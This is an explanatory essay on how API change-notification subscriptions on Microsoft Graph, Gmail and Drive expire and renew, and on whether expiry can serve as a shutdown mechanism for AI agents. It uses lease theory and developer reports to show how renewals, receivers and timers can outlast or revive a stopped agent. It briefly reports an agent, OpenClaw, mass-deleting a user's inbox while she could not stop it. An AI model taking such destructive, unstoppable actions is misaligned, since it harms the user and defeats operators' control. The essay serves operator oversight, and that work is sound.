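# Expiry and Mandatory Renewal of API Change-Notification Subscriptions as a Shutdown Mechanism

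## What is a change-notification subscription, and why does its expiry bear on shutdown?

A change-notification subscription is a standing request for an online service to report changes to some of the data it holds, such as new mail in an inbox or an edit to a file. Microsoft Graph, the interface that outside software uses to reach Outlook, OneDrive and Teams, offers these subscriptions. Gmail and Google Drive do too, though Google calls them watches or notification channels. All of these services limit how long a subscription lasts. If nobody renews it, it expires and the reports stop.

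Most developers experience this rule as a chore, but it also matters to anyone who has to switch off an AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out through other software. Requests the agent made to Microsoft and Google may remain in force after the agent is gone. Stopping agents became a practical concern in 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, watched the open-source agent OpenClaw mass-delete messages in her inbox, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

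### Polling and push

Software can detect changes by polling, which means checking the platform at intervals for anything new. This is simple but wasteful. Nylas, a company that sells developers a single interface to many mail providers, gives the example of a job that lists a mailbox's messages every minute. Most of its calls find nothing, and it can still be 60 seconds behind. Gmail also caps the number of calls a project may make, so a program that polls many mailboxes soon reaches the limit.

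The alternative to polling is push, in which the software registers once and the platform sends it a message whenever a change occurs. Google's guide for Gmail developers, *Push Notifications*, recommends this method because it saves the network and computing costs of polling. Microsoft's *Set up notifications for changes in resource data* suggests it for software that must react in near real time, or that would otherwise poll so often that Microsoft would throttle its requests.

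Platforms usually send push messages to a webhook, a web address that accepts a message when an event occurs. The software at that address is the receiver. Gmail first publishes each notification to a topic, a named channel in Google's message-relay service Cloud Pub/Sub, which then forwards the notification to a webhook or keeps it until the receiver fetches it. In Pub/Sub, "subscription" means the link between the topic and the receiver, but it is Gmail's watch on the mailbox that expires unless renewed.

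When an operator shuts down a program that polls, its requests stop too. If the program relies on push instead, the instruction it registered with another company remains in place after the program ends.

### From creation to lapse

To create a subscription on Microsoft Graph, a program sends a request that specifies the data to watch, the kinds of change to report, the receiver's address and an expiry time. It also supplies a secret string, which Graph repeats in every notification so that the receiver can recognise a forgery. Graph then checks the address by sending it a token, which the receiver must return in plain text within 10 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Receive change notifications through webhooks*. If the receiver fails, Graph doesn't create the subscription.

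Google's *Notifications for resource changes* describes a similar process for Drive. The program chooses an identifier for the new channel, gives the receiver's address and can request an expiry time, which Drive shortens if it exceeds Drive's own limit. Drive then sends the receiver a message to show that notifications are starting. For Gmail, the program names the Pub/Sub topic and can also specify which mail labels to watch. Gmail returns an expiry time and a history number, which marks the state of the mailbox at that moment.

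The notifications carry little data. A basic Graph notification gives the identifier of the item that changed, though Graph also offers "rich" notifications that include the data. Drive's notification about a file has an empty body and a few headers, and Gmail's contains an email address and a new history number. To read the new message or see the edit, the receiver normally has to request it from the platform, using its own permission. A notification therefore serves mainly to start another action, and the subscription and that action together form a trigger. An operator who shuts down an agent cares about the whole trigger, because a notification is harmless if it arrives at a dead address but can lead a working script to send mail or move files.

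Renewal takes a different form on each platform:

- On Graph, a program sends a request with a later expiry time, and the same subscription continues.
- On Gmail, it repeats the original watch call. Google requires this at least every seven days and recommends doing it daily.
- On Drive, it cannot extend a channel at all. It has to create a new one under a new identifier as the old one nears its end, and for a while both may be active.

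The renewing system is the software that renews a subscription before it expires. Graph and Drive both include the expiry time in their notifications, which helps the system renew on time. The maximum lifetime of a Graph subscription ranges from an hour to about 30 days, depending on the kind of data.

A subscription can end early if somebody deletes it, using a delete request in Graph or a stop call in Gmail or Drive. The caller needs the right credentials. If an ordinary user's account created a Drive channel, only that user can stop it, and only through the same client, the registered application that made the original request. An operator who has the agent's machine but cannot sign in as that user through that client cannot delete the channel directly.

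A subscription that isn't renewed lapses at its expiry time. On Graph, Microsoft then deletes it and sends no more notifications. The operator needs no credentials for this and doesn't need to know that the subscription existed.

### Tokens and grants

Every request to create or renew a subscription must include an access token, a short-lived credential that proves the software has permission. The token for a Graph subscription generally expires within an hour. Tokens are issued under a grant, the permission that a user or administrator gives the software to read data and create subscriptions. People usually give this permission through OAuth, a standard that lets them authorise a program without sharing a password. Software with a lasting grant can keep obtaining new access tokens for as long as the grant remains in force.

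Tokens and subscriptions therefore expire separately. Microsoft warns that the token may expire before the subscription does. If it does, Graph withholds the notifications and retries each one for up to four hours. A program that renews the subscription also refreshes the token. When a subscription lapses, the grant behind it remains, so a program that still holds the grant can create a new subscription a minute later.

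An operator can also block the credentials an agent needs for its work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that does this. Blocking credentials should work faster than waiting for an expiry date, but somebody has to notice the problem and give the order.

### Platform, receiver and renewing system

Sometimes the agent is nearly the same thing as the software that receives notifications and renews subscriptions. OpenClaw, for example, runs inside a long-lived process called the Gateway. Once the Gateway's owner has configured a Gmail account, the Gateway starts the program that serves the Gmail watch and renews the watch automatically, according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. OpenClaw's *Webhooks* gives the default renewal interval as 12 hours. If the owner kills the Gateway and everything it started,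 both the agent and the renewals stop.

Even here, an ordinary timed loop renews the watch without any decision from the language model. If the owner only interrupts the agent's current task, the loop keeps running. If the owner stops the Gateway and something later restarts it, such as a reboot on a machine set up to launch it, the Gateway resumes the watch.

Other arrangements separate the pieces further. Torq, which sells security automation, advises customers who watch a Gmail mailbox to build a separate scheduled workflow that renews the watch every three days. That workflow would presumably keep renewing the watch after someone switched off the workflow that handles the mail. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent's author edits its event triggers in a different product, Power Automate. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* mentions a warning, shown before publication,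 that the agent will use the author's credentials.

Alternatively, a third company may do everything except the final step. Nylas advertises that it manages renewals for customers who use its webhooks. Zapier connects thousands of apps to one another, and its *Using Triggers* describes an "inbox" for developers, in which Zapier handles the subscription and stores incoming events until the customer's code collects them. In such a case, Google or Microsoft may run the platform and a start-up the renewing system, while the customer runs the agent. Each program is then controlled by a different organisation, and the customer can kill only the agent.

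The companies offer this as a convenience, and it is useful because a missed renewal means missed mail. A good integration therefore keeps renewals from depending on any fragile part of the system. This is a problem for shutdown because the agent is one of the parts that may fail, and renewals would then continue without it.

### The agent stopped at noon on Monday

Suppose an AI agent handles mail and files for one person. It holds a subscription to her Outlook inbox, a watch on her Gmail account and a channel that reports changes in her Google Drive. At noon on a Monday, the agent's operator stops its process.

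Neither Microsoft nor Google receives any signal that the process has stopped. When a message reaches the Outlook inbox at 12:05, Graph sends a notification, on average within a minute according to Microsoft. If the receiver was part of the stopped process, Graph gets no response, retries at lengthening intervals for up to four hours, and then stops. But if the receiver is a separate program, it accepts the notification and does whatever its owner set it up to do, which might include starting the agent. OpenClaw can accept events at a web address and wake the agent when one arrives, a sensible design for an assistant that should respond to new mail. A similar receiver on another machine, if it could launch the process afresh, would have restarted the agent about five minutes after the operator shut it down.

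Expiry might solve this problem. Once the agent is stopped, nobody renews the three subscriptions. The platform drops each one when it expires, and after some days or weeks no notifications are left to trigger anything. The operator would not have to list the agent's subscriptions or persuade two large companies to delete them. On this view, a subscription is a lease, a right that ends after a fixed term unless its holder renews it.

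Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports a similar proposal for AI hardware. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI suggested that each data-center chip should need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if the message does not come. A subscription likewise ends if no renewal signal arrives, but there is a large difference in who sends the signal. In Nitzberg's proposal, an overseer sends it and can withhold it. On Graph, Gmail and Drive, any software on the subscriber's side that holds a suitable grant can send it, so the operator can withhold it only by stopping all the software that sends it.

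The hope fails if someone else renews the subscription. Perhaps the operator's colleague followed advice like Torq's and set up a scheduled workflow for the Gmail watch, or the agent's developer bought the Outlook connection from a company that handles renewals. Then a program that Monday's shutdown never touched extends the subscription every few days or hours, so it has no effective end date. Shortening the maximum lifetime would only make that program renew more often.

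Letting a subscription expire also fails as a shutdown mechanism if something else keeps acting. The agent may have created timed jobs that need no notification. OpenClaw saves its scheduled jobs to disk, so they survive a restart of the Gateway. A store like Zapier's may still hold events that arrived before the lapse, which another program can collect. Some Gmail triggers don't use a watch at all. Composio, which connects agents to outside apps, has Outlook push events to it but polls Gmail on a schedule. It forwards both to the customer's address in the same format, so a customer who looked only at the incoming messages could not tell which of them depended on a subscription that might lapse.

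Google's advice makes this kind of failure more likely. Notifications sometimes arrive late or get lost, so Google tells Gmail developers to write software that still works without them, for example by requesting the mailbox's recent history when no notification has come for a while. Suppose a second program, with its own grant to the same Gmail account, follows this advice. When the watch lapses, the program stops receiving notifications, just as it would if they were delayed or lost, so it goes back to polling.

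## What does a lease guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for file servers, to keep copies of a file on many machines consistent even when some of the machines crashed. They specified which failures their leases could withstand, so their paper is a good place to check how far a subscription resembles a lease.

### The 1989 protocol

A workstation without a disk has to fetch its programs and documents from a server. To save time, it keeps copies in a cache in its own memory. If another workstation then changes a file, the cached copy is out of date. Some file systems of the 1980s avoided using outdated copies by checking with the server before every read, which was slow. Others relied on the network to deliver every message about a change, and they failed when one got lost.

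A lease lets the workstation skip the check for a limited time:

1. The workstation fetches a file, and the server sends a lease with it for a fixed term.
2. During the term, the workstation reads its copy without contacting the server. The server, for its part, lets nobody change the file without this workstation's approval.
3. After the term, the workstation must extend the lease before it reads the file again. If the file has changed, it also gets the new version.
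4. When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval, and each one that approves discards its copy. The server makes the change once every leaseholder has either approved or run out of time.

In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation runs the typesetting program latex under a 10-second lease. If the user runs latex again 5 seconds later, the workstation uses its cached copy and sends no message. If an administrator installs a new version, the server delays the installation until every leaseholder has approved.

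A leaseholder that doesn't answer may have crashed, or it may have lost its connection and still be reading its copy. The server cannot tell which, so in either case it waits for the lease to run out, which takes 10 seconds at most, and then makes the change. A server that crashes must honour the leases it granted before the crash. The easiest way is to record the longest term it ever granted and delay all changes for that long after it restarts.

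As a result, crashes and lost messages can cause delays, but no workstation reads an out-of-date copy. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, whose server promised, with no time limit, to notify a workstation whenever a cached file changed. This promise resembles a change-notification subscription that never expires. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it made the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old copy. To limit this problem, workstations polled the server every ten minutes.

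### Clocks

Both sides have to measure the term, and the holder must stop relying on the lease before it expires on the server. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may change a file while the workstation still relies on its copy. The opposite errors only cause some extra traffic. The clocks have to run at nearly the same speed, but they don't have to show the same time, because the server can state the term as a duration.

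Newer systems build in a margin for clock drift. *Bodega* (2025), a design for databases that keep copies on several machines, treats a lease as a promise from one machine to another. The holder stops relying on the lease slightly before the term ends, and the machine that granted it waits slightly longer than the term. If the term is 10 seconds and the clocks could drift apart by a tenth of a second in that time, the holder stops at 9.9 seconds and the granter waits until 10.1.

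A margin doesn't help if the program checks it wrongly. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examines a method for a group of machines to agree on who holds a lease. The published code reads the clock twice while checking whether a lease is still valid. If the program pauses between the readings and the lease expires, a subtraction that should give a negative number gives an enormous positive one, so the check passes and the machine starts using an expired lease. Keyspace, one implementation of the method, also broadcasts that number as the lease's duration.

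### Choosing the term

Shortening the term increases the number of renewals but reduces the wait when a holder is unreachable. Gray and Cheriton calculated how many messages the server handles for a given term. Suppose N workstations each read a file R times per second and write to it W times per second, and S of them hold a copy at each write. Let T be the effective term at the workstation, which is the term the server grants minus the time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for clock error.

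One renewal takes two messages, a request and a reply. It covers the read that prompted it and, on average, RT further reads. Each write takes S messages, one request for approval that goes to all the holders at once and S − 1 replies (the writer's own approval comes with its request). The server therefore handles this many messages per second:

2NR / (1 + RT) + NSW

With no lease at all, every read needs a check, and the server handles 2NR messages. Gray and Cheriton define a benefit factor, α = 2R / (SW), which measures how much reading there is compared with shared writing. A lease reduces the server's load if α is greater than 1 and

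T > 1 / (R(α − 1))

If α is 1 or less, no lease term is long enough to help. A very short lease can also be worse than none, because a lease that expires before it arrives delays writers without helping readers.

They applied the formula to V, an experimental distributed system, using a record of the files one workstation opened while recompiling V's file server. The workstation made 0.864 reads per second, so a 10-second lease covers about 9.6 reads and should cut checking traffic to roughly a tenth, which is what they found for a file with no sharing. Checking had made up 30% of the server's traffic, so the total fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of the total with an infinite lease. If ten workstations shared each file, the total fell by 20%. On a slower network, where each round trip took a tenth of a second, responses would be 10.1% slower with a 10-second lease than with an infinite one, and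 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease.

These figures come from a model more than from a running system. The record covers only one workstation, so Gray and Cheriton calculated the effects of sharing. A later review of the paper, also titled *Leases*, criticizes the evaluation as many steps removed from reality. But the main result doesn't depend on fine detail. According to the review, reads made up 96% of the workload, which puts α between 4 and 5 for ten sharing workstations. At that level, a lease's savings exceed its overhead once it lasts about a third of a second.

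For notification subscriptions, the formula instead implies that a platform should grant subscriptions that last forever. Nobody needs a subscriber's approval to change a file or send an email, so the part of the formula for approvals, NSW, drops out. That leaves only the part for renewals, which always shrinks as the subscription gets longer. The main reason to limit subscriptions is that subscribers disappear without cancelling, which the formula does not account for.

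### Soft state

Network engineers use the term soft state for information that a machine discards unless it is regularly refreshed. In *On the Robustness of Soft State Protocols*, Lui, Misra and Rubenstein contrast it with hard state, which normally stays until a message removes it. A hard-state system may also have a timeout, but only for emergencies. In a soft-state system, information normally expires by timeout, and a message to remove it sooner is optional. Subscriptions on Graph, Gmail and Drive fit this description, since a program can delete one early but doesn't have to.

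Refreshing too often wastes messages, while refreshing too rarely leaves abandoned entries in place for longer. Lui and colleagues found that hard state is more efficient if the designer knows in advance how the network will behave, but soft state copes better with unexpected conditions. They modelled a server with room for 32 connections and attackers who reserve a connection and leave without closing it. They tested one timer set to ten times the average session length and another set to a tenth of it. With the long timer, the server turned away almost 30% of requests when attackers made up only 10% of the traffic. With the short timer, it kept working even when attackers made up 30%.

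### How leases reached web notifications

Internet telephony uses the same arrangement. *SIP-Specific Event Notification* (Roach, 2012) requires a phone subscribed to updates on a colleague's availability to repeat its subscription request before the term runs out. The other side may grant a shorter term than the phone requested, even zero, but never a longer one.

Leases arrived on the web with PubSubHubbub, a system for following blogs and news feeds without polling. In *PubSubHubbub Core 0.3* (Fitzpatrick, Slatkin and Atkins, 2010), a server called a hub kept the list of subscriptions and passed each update from publishers to subscribers. Subscribers could request a term in a field named lease_seconds, which Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared to the leases under which a network lends addresses to devices. A subscriber who left the field empty got a permanent subscription, but the hub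 had to check periodically that the subscriber still wanted it, and drop the subscription if the checks kept failing.

The next version dropped these checks and required subscribers to renew for themselves. Singpolyma (2013), in *Not getting refresh pings*, asked why subscriptions through Google's hub had begun to expire. Roman, who looked after the hub, answered that automatic renewal had filled hubs with "garbage subscriptions" and given subscribers a false sense of security, since the hub might fail to reach them when it checked. The change also matters for shutdown because, under the old rules, a receiver that answered every check automatically could keep a subscription alive with no system renewing it.

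PubSubHubbub later became WebSub, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The current version, by Genestoux (2026), in *WebSub*, sets these rules:

- The subscriber may propose a term in lease_seconds, but the hub chooses it and tells the subscriber how many seconds it has granted.
- The subscriber must repeat its request before the term ends.
- The hub must enforce the expiry and must never grant a perpetual subscription. The standard recommends short terms and calls 10 days a good default.
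- Before the hub accepts a new request or a renewal, it sends a random string to the receiver, which must return it. If the receiver fails to do so, the old term simply runs on to its end.
- If the hub cannot deliver an update, it must still keep the subscription until the term ends and try again when the next update comes.

Under these rules, an operator who shuts down the receiver also blocks renewals, because a receiver that is off can't return the string. The subscription still lasts until the end of its term.

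Hubs are free to choose the term, and they do so in different ways. In an undated thread on Twitch's developer forum, *`Subscriptions` webhooks ignores lease_seconds param?*, a developer found that Twitch always granted one kind of subscription for 13,549 seconds, a little under four hours. Someone replied that Twitch shortened each subscription to the remaining life of the access token used to request it. Unlike a Graph subscription, this kind cannot outlast its token.

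### A file lease and a subscription compared

| | File lease | Notification subscription |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder gets | Use of a cached copy, and a say over changes by others | Messages about changes that others make freely |
| Who waits for it to expire | Anyone who wants to change the file while a holder is unreachable | Nobody in normal use, but the operator after a shutdown |
| If it ends too early | The holder may read out-of-date data | The receiver misses changes |
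| If it ends too late | Writers wait longer than they need to | Unwanted notifications continue and may set off actions |

A file server that cannot determine whether a lease has expired should wait a little longer, which is safe, rather than risk acting too early. But an operator who has just stopped an agent would rather have its subscription end too early, which is inconvenient, than too late, which is dangerous.

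Most developers worry about early expiry. In *hub renewal best practice?* (2013), a user of Google's hub asked for warning of future changes, to prevent subscriptions from "suddenly expiring". Late expiry gets less attention because it seldom breaks anything. Alvefur (2016), in *mod_pubsub_hub*, changed subscription software to request one-day leases after discovering that a test subscription was still active years later. Either that subscription had no end date or something had been renewing it, and a one-day lease would solve only the first problem.

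A subscription is more dependable than a file lease in one respect. A file lease works only if the holder checks its own clock and stops using its copy on time. When a subscription expires, the platform stops sending notifications regardless of the subscriber's clock or cooperation.

### A holder that keeps renewing

Gray and Cheriton limited their guarantee to non-Byzantine failures. In a Byzantine failure, a machine behaves wrongly instead of just stopping, for instance by sending false messages. They count a faulty clock as Byzantine. Their lease therefore handles a workstation that crashes or loses its connection, but doesn't protect against one that keeps using a file after its lease has run out.

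The rules allow a holder to keep renewing its lease. Workstations may extend their leases before they expire, to spare the user a delay. Gray and Cheriton point out that an idle workstation would then keep extending leases on files that nobody is reading, which they treated as a matter of efficiency. Similarly, OpenClaw's timer keeps renewing a Gmail watch when the agent has nothing to do.

The soft-state results have the same limit. The attackers in the model by Lui and colleagues reserve a connection and leave, so a short timer soon frees it. If they stayed and kept refreshing it, the timer would never expire. *T-Lease* (2021) protects a lease from an attacker who tries to corrupt it, but a holder that renews on time still keeps its lease.

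Gray and Cheriton describe one arrangement without this weakness. For system files that many workstations read and that rarely change, the server broadcasts lease extensions to all the workstations at regular intervals. To change a file, the server leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for it to expire. The workstations don't request these extensions, so they can't prolong a lease that the server has stopped extending. Nitzberg's proposal for AI chips gives an overseer the same power.

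### A holder that wakes up after its lease has ended

Some systems treat an expired lease as a sign that the holder has failed. *T-Lease* describes FaRM, one such system, in which each machine keeps a lease with a manager and renews it five times per term. If a lease expires, the manager assumes that the machine has failed and reorganises the remaining machines. This is a sensible way to decide when to hand work over, but a machine whose lease has expired may only be slow.

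Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains what can go wrong when a scheduler leases programming tasks to AI agents. If worker A runs short of memory and pauses, it stops renewing its lease, the lease expires, and the scheduler gives the task to worker B. When A resumes, it has received no notice that it lost the task, so it finishes and writes its result over B's. The same thing can happen without a pause if A sends a change just before its lease expires and the network delivers it afterwards. Jarmak concludes that a lease determines when the scheduler may reassign a task but "does not guarantee a single writer".

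One remedy is to make the holder stop itself. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) runs a program inside an enclave, a part of memory that the processor shields from other software. Whenever the program reads the time, the surrounding software checks whether the lease has expired. If it has, the program waits while the software tries to get an extension, and the software shuts the program down if it can't get one. This stops the program as well as its notifications, but a change already on its way through the network can still arrive.

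Jarmak's remedy also handles late changes. Each task has an ownership number, which goes up whenever the scheduler reassigns it. If A received the task as number 7, B receives it as number 8. Every change must carry its worker's number, and the place where the change would take effect, such as the main copy of the code, rejects anything below 8. The scheduler can't check this when it assigns the work, because A's number was still valid then. Jarmak traces the idea to Chubby, a lock service that Burrows described in 2006, in which servers checked a similar number instead of trusting that a client still held its lock.

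Jarmak's number goes up when the scheduler reassigns a task. An operator who permanently shuts down an agent doesn't reassign its task, so she would have to raise the number herself. Gmail and Graph have no such number, but they check the access token on each request, so the nearest equivalent is to revoke the agent's grant.

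## How do subscriptions expire and renew on Microsoft Graph?

Every request to create a Graph subscription must include an expiry time in the expirationDateTime field, and Microsoft sets a maximum subscription length for each kind of data. If a program asks for less than 45 minutes, Graph grants 45, so a developer cannot rely on expiry alone to end notifications ten minutes after an agent stops.

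### Creating a subscription

Suppose an agent's software asks Microsoft Graph at 9:00 on a Monday for notifications about new mail in one inbox until 9:00 on Saturday. Graph checks the request and tests the receiver's address with a token. If the software has given a second address for messages about the subscription itself, Graph tests that one too. Graph then replies with the expiry time and an identifier, which the software will need to renew or delete the subscription.

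Graph may return an earlier expiry time than the one requested. Nemeth (2025), in *Creating/updating change notification subscriptions does not return the expected ExpirationDateTime value*, describes requesting 10,065 minutes for a mail subscription, just under the seven days that Microsoft allows, and usually getting about one day. One day is the limit for mail subscriptions whose notifications include the data, but Nemeth doesn't mention asking for it. To find out when a subscription will end, an operator should check the date Graph returned, because the agent's settings show only what it requested.

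An operator may also have to look for more than one subscription. According to Microsoft, Graph rejects a request for a subscription that covers the same data and the same kinds of change as an existing one. But Wei (2025), in *Clarification on Duplicate Subscription Behavior for Microsoft Graph Webhook Notifications*, reports that Graph accepted such duplicates for a mailbox and sent a separate notification for each one when mail arrived. Each duplicate has its own identifier and expiry time. If an agent creates a new subscription each time it starts, it could leave several behind, and the operator would have to wait for the last one to expire.

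### Maximum lifetimes

The current limits include:

| Data | Maximum in minutes | In hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (whether someone is available in Teams) | 60 | 1 hour |
| Outlook mail, events and contacts, if notifications include the data | 1,440 | 1 day |
| Teams messages | 4,320 | 3 days |
| Outlook mail, events and contacts, if they don't | 10,080 | 7 days |
| Users, groups and other directory objects | 41,760 | 29 days |
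| OneDrive items | 42,300 | 29 days and 9 hours |

These limits don't correspond to how much damage a trigger could do. A script that reacts to changed files may overwrite or delete other files, yet its subscription can last almost a month. A subscription that reports whether a colleague is in a meeting needs renewing every hour.

Expiry also frees up room for other subscribers. Microsoft allows 1,000 active subscriptions per mailbox, counted across all applications, and 10,000 per organisation for most Teams data. Once an organisation reaches a limit, Graph rejects new subscriptions of that kind. Without expiry, unused subscriptions would count towards these limits until someone deleted them.

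Many developers still use an older limit on how long Outlook subscriptions last. Microsoft (2016) set the maximum at 4,230 minutes, a little under three days, in a post about a preview version of Graph's webhooks. Six years later, Ahmed (2022), in *Why am I receiving "reauthorizationRequired" lifecycle notifications when creating webhook subscriptions*, took the same figure from the documentation. Pipedream, which connects apps to one another, renews its customers' Outlook subscriptions every two days because they supposedly expire in about three, according to a 2026 forum thread, *Why do Outlook triggers deployed via Connect stop working*.

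The outdated figure is harmless for developers because it only makes them renew more often than necessary. But an operator who relies on it after a shutdown might expect an Outlook subscription to expire by Thursday when it could last until the following Monday. The 4,230-minute limit is still correct for some other data, such as To Do tasks, and is easy to misread as the 4,320-minute limit for Teams messages.

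Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about Teams. The overview of Teams notifications gives a maximum of 60 minutes for any subscription, while the main table allows three days for most Teams data. The table is more detailed, and Microsoft has rules for Teams subscriptions longer than an hour, which would make no sense if 60 minutes were the limit. Three days is therefore the better assumption for an operator without other information.

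### Renewal and lapse

The agent's software renews a Graph subscription by sending a PATCH request, the web's standard method for changing part of an existing record. The maximum lifetime counts from the time of this request. The software could therefore extend Monday's inbox subscription on Friday for another seven days, and again the next Thursday. Microsoft sets no limit on the number of renewals. For Teams, it says a program can keep renewing as long as it has permission to read the data.

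A program can also use a PATCH request to change the receiver's address, according to Microsoft's renewal instructions. This is convenient for a developer who moves an application to a new server. After a shutdown, however, a system that is still running and renewing the subscription could redirect notifications from the receiver that was shut down to a working one, without creating a new subscription.

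In Graph, unlike in WebSub, the receiver doesn't seem to take part in an ordinary renewal, so turning it off wouldn't prevent one. Microsoft describes Graph's token exchange as part of creating a subscription and doesn't mention one for a renewal that changes only the expiration date. A system could apparently keep renewing a subscription for years after its receiver has ceased to exist.

Microsoft also does not list an unresponsive receiver as a cause of a subscription ending. Its guide describes only the effect on notifications. If more than 10% of a receiver's responses take longer than 10 seconds within a 10-minute window, Graph delays new notifications by 10 seconds. Above 15%, it drops them for up to 10 minutes at a time.

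Once a subscription has expired, a PATCH request to renew it fails with a 404 (not found) error, and the program has to create a new subscription and pass the receiver check again.

Some systems don't create a replacement subscription when renewal fails. The Pipedream thread describes an Outlook trigger that worked normally until about 19:02 UTC on 15 July 2026, then stopped firing. Pipedream's timer tried to renew the subscription at 08:18 on 17 July and again at 08:18 on 19 July, and got a 404 error each time. It never created a replacement, so the trigger didn't recover. If the timer had also renewed the subscription for its usual three days on the morning of 15 July, the subscription disappeared well before its expiry date, and something other than expiry removed it.

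The customer who reported this defect was losing mail events and wanted Pipedream to fix it. The same defect would be useful to an operator trying to shut down an agent, because a system that can only extend subscriptions cannot restore one that has expired.

### Reauthorising without renewing

Because the access token behind a subscription generally lasts only about an hour, a program has to give Graph fresh proof of its permission from time to time. Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications* describes two ways to do this:

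- **Reauthorising.** The program sends an empty request to an address that ends in "/reauthorize". Graph accepts the new token and leaves the expiry date alone.
- **Renewing.** The program sends a PATCH request with a later expiry time. Graph accepts the new token and also extends the subscription.

If the agent's software reauthorises Monday's subscription every hour but never renews it, the subscription still ends at 9:00 on Saturday.

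In theory, this gives an operator a much shorter lease than the expiry date does. If she stops the agent and everything that reauthorises or renews its subscriptions, the token should expire within about an hour. Graph would then withhold notifications, even though the subscription had days left.

An access token's expiry can't be relied on to stop notifications promptly. Microsoft says that notifications may continue "for a while" after Graph sends a reauthorisation request, and gives no limit. Pipedream's renewal timer ran only every two days, yet the customer received mail events normally until the trigger failed. Unless some other part of Pipedream's software was reauthorising the subscription in between, Graph must have kept delivering notifications long after a one-hour token would have expired.

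A program with a valid token can also reverse a pause by reauthorising the subscription before it expires, and notifications then resume. An operator who sees that notifications have stopped therefore cannot conclude that the subscription is gone.

### Lifecycle notifications

Graph can warn a program about trouble with a subscription by sending it a lifecycle notification. This is a message about the subscription itself. It contains the subscription's identifier, its expiry time and the name of the event, but nothing about the mail or files that the subscription covers. There are three such events:

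| Event | Meaning | Data for which Graph sends it |
|---|---|---|
| reauthorizationRequired | The token or the subscription is about to expire, or an administrator has withdrawn the app's permission | All |
| subscriptionRemoved | Graph has removed the subscription, and the program must create a new one | Outlook mail, events and contacts; Teams messages |
| missed | Graph may have failed to deliver some notifications, for example because it was throttling them | Outlook mail, events and contacts |

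A program can renew its subscription whenever it receives a reauthorizationRequired warning, so it doesn't need a timer for renewals. If the program misses an event, Microsoft advises fetching all the data again and looking for changes.

To get lifecycle notifications, a program must supply an address for them when it creates the subscription. This can be the same address that receives the ordinary notifications. Graph requires it for Teams data if the expiry time is more than an hour away, and returns an error if it is missing. For all other data it is optional. A program can't add the address to an existing subscription, so it has to remove the subscription and create a new one.

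Developers have found the reauthorizationRequired warnings erratic. Microsoft tells them to be ready for anything from one every few minutes to hardly any. Ahmed received one immediately after creating a subscription with a 60-minute term. Gentles (2023), in *How to receive lifecycle notifications for event subscriptions*, also tried a one-hour term, for calendar events, and received the message about a minute before the subscription expired, which left little time to renew.

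In *Outlook message subscription reveived nothing about lifecycle event "reauthorizationRequired"*, Yan (2024) reports waiting for a mail subscription to expire and receiving neither a warning beforehand nor a subscriptionRemoved message afterwards. The lifecycle address was working, because it did receive missed events. This is a single report, but it fits Microsoft's description of subscriptionRemoved, which concerns changes in the conditions of access and doesn't mention ordinary expiry. An operator waiting for an agent's subscriptions to lapse shouldn't expect a notification from Graph when they do.

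### What ends a subscription early

Some changes to a user's account end her Outlook subscriptions before their expiry date. Microsoft's *Subscription lifetime changes for Outlook resources* (2019) announced three of them:

- Somebody changes or resets the password of the user who created the subscription.
- Somebody disables that user's account.
- The subscription is for a device managed through Intune, Microsoft's system for controlling company phones and computers, and the device no longer complies with the company's rules.

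The announcement covers mail, calendars, contacts and tasks, and applies only to apps that use what Microsoft calls delegated permissions. Such an app acts for a signed-in user and, in Outlook, can subscribe only to that user's mailbox. Microsoft states that the change doesn't affect apps that create subscriptions under application permissions. These apps act in their own name, without a signed-in user, and can subscribe to any mailbox in the tenant, which is the organisation's own section of Microsoft's cloud.

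Suppose an employee named Anna uses an AI assistant that signs in as her, and her company also runs an AI agent that reads every employee's mail under an application permission. Both have subscriptions to Anna's inbox. If the IT department resets Anna's password or disables her account, the assistant's subscription ends but the company agent's continues. An operator used to stopping personal assistants this way could easily believe the company's agent had stopped too.

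Even for the assistant, the effect of the password reset may be brief. Microsoft tells developers that an app that loses its subscription this way should immediately try to create another and, if that fails, ask the user to sign in again. Whether the assistant can replace its subscription depends on its grant.

In 2019, Graph removed these subscriptions silently, and an app detected the removal only when its next renewal failed with a 404 error. Microsoft was working on a way to notify apps at the time, and Graph now has the subscriptionRemoved event for Outlook. The event may not always arrive, since Gentles received no lifecycle notification after changing the subscribed user's password. It is unclear from Gentles's post whether Graph had removed the subscription without a message or left it in place.

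When a tenant administrator withdraws an app's permission, Graph sends reauthorizationRequired and eventually stops delivering notifications. Microsoft doesn't limit this rule to Outlook or to apps that act for a user, so it should also stop the agent that reads everyone's mail. But Microsoft describes a pause in delivery and doesn't say that Graph deletes the subscription. The app may retry later and will succeed if the administrator has restored the permission. If the subscription has expired by then, the app also needs a new one, as Microsoft explains for Outlook.

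### Who can list and delete subscriptions

An app can always list the subscriptions it created, but when it acts for a user, it can list only those it made for that user, rather than all those it made in the tenant, which it can list when it acts in its own name. To list subscriptions made by other apps, it needs the delegated permission Subscription.Read.All, which an administrator has to approve, according to its reference entry, *Subscription.Read.All*.

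The subscriptions visible with this permission depend on who has signed in. An ordinary user sees those that any app has created for her. A Global Administrator, who has the highest level of control over a tenant, sees those created "by any app for any user in the directory", according to Microsoft. This includes apps made by other companies. The administrator can discover that a start-up's agent has been monitoring an employee's inbox, even if the employee never mentioned it.

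Each entry in the list identifies the app, the data covered, the receiver's address, the expiry time and the subscription's creator. The creator is a user if the app was acting for one, and otherwise the app's own identity in the tenant. The entry leaves out the secret string that Graph includes in notifications. An administrator can use the list to work out when each subscription will expire and which Outlook subscriptions a password reset would end.

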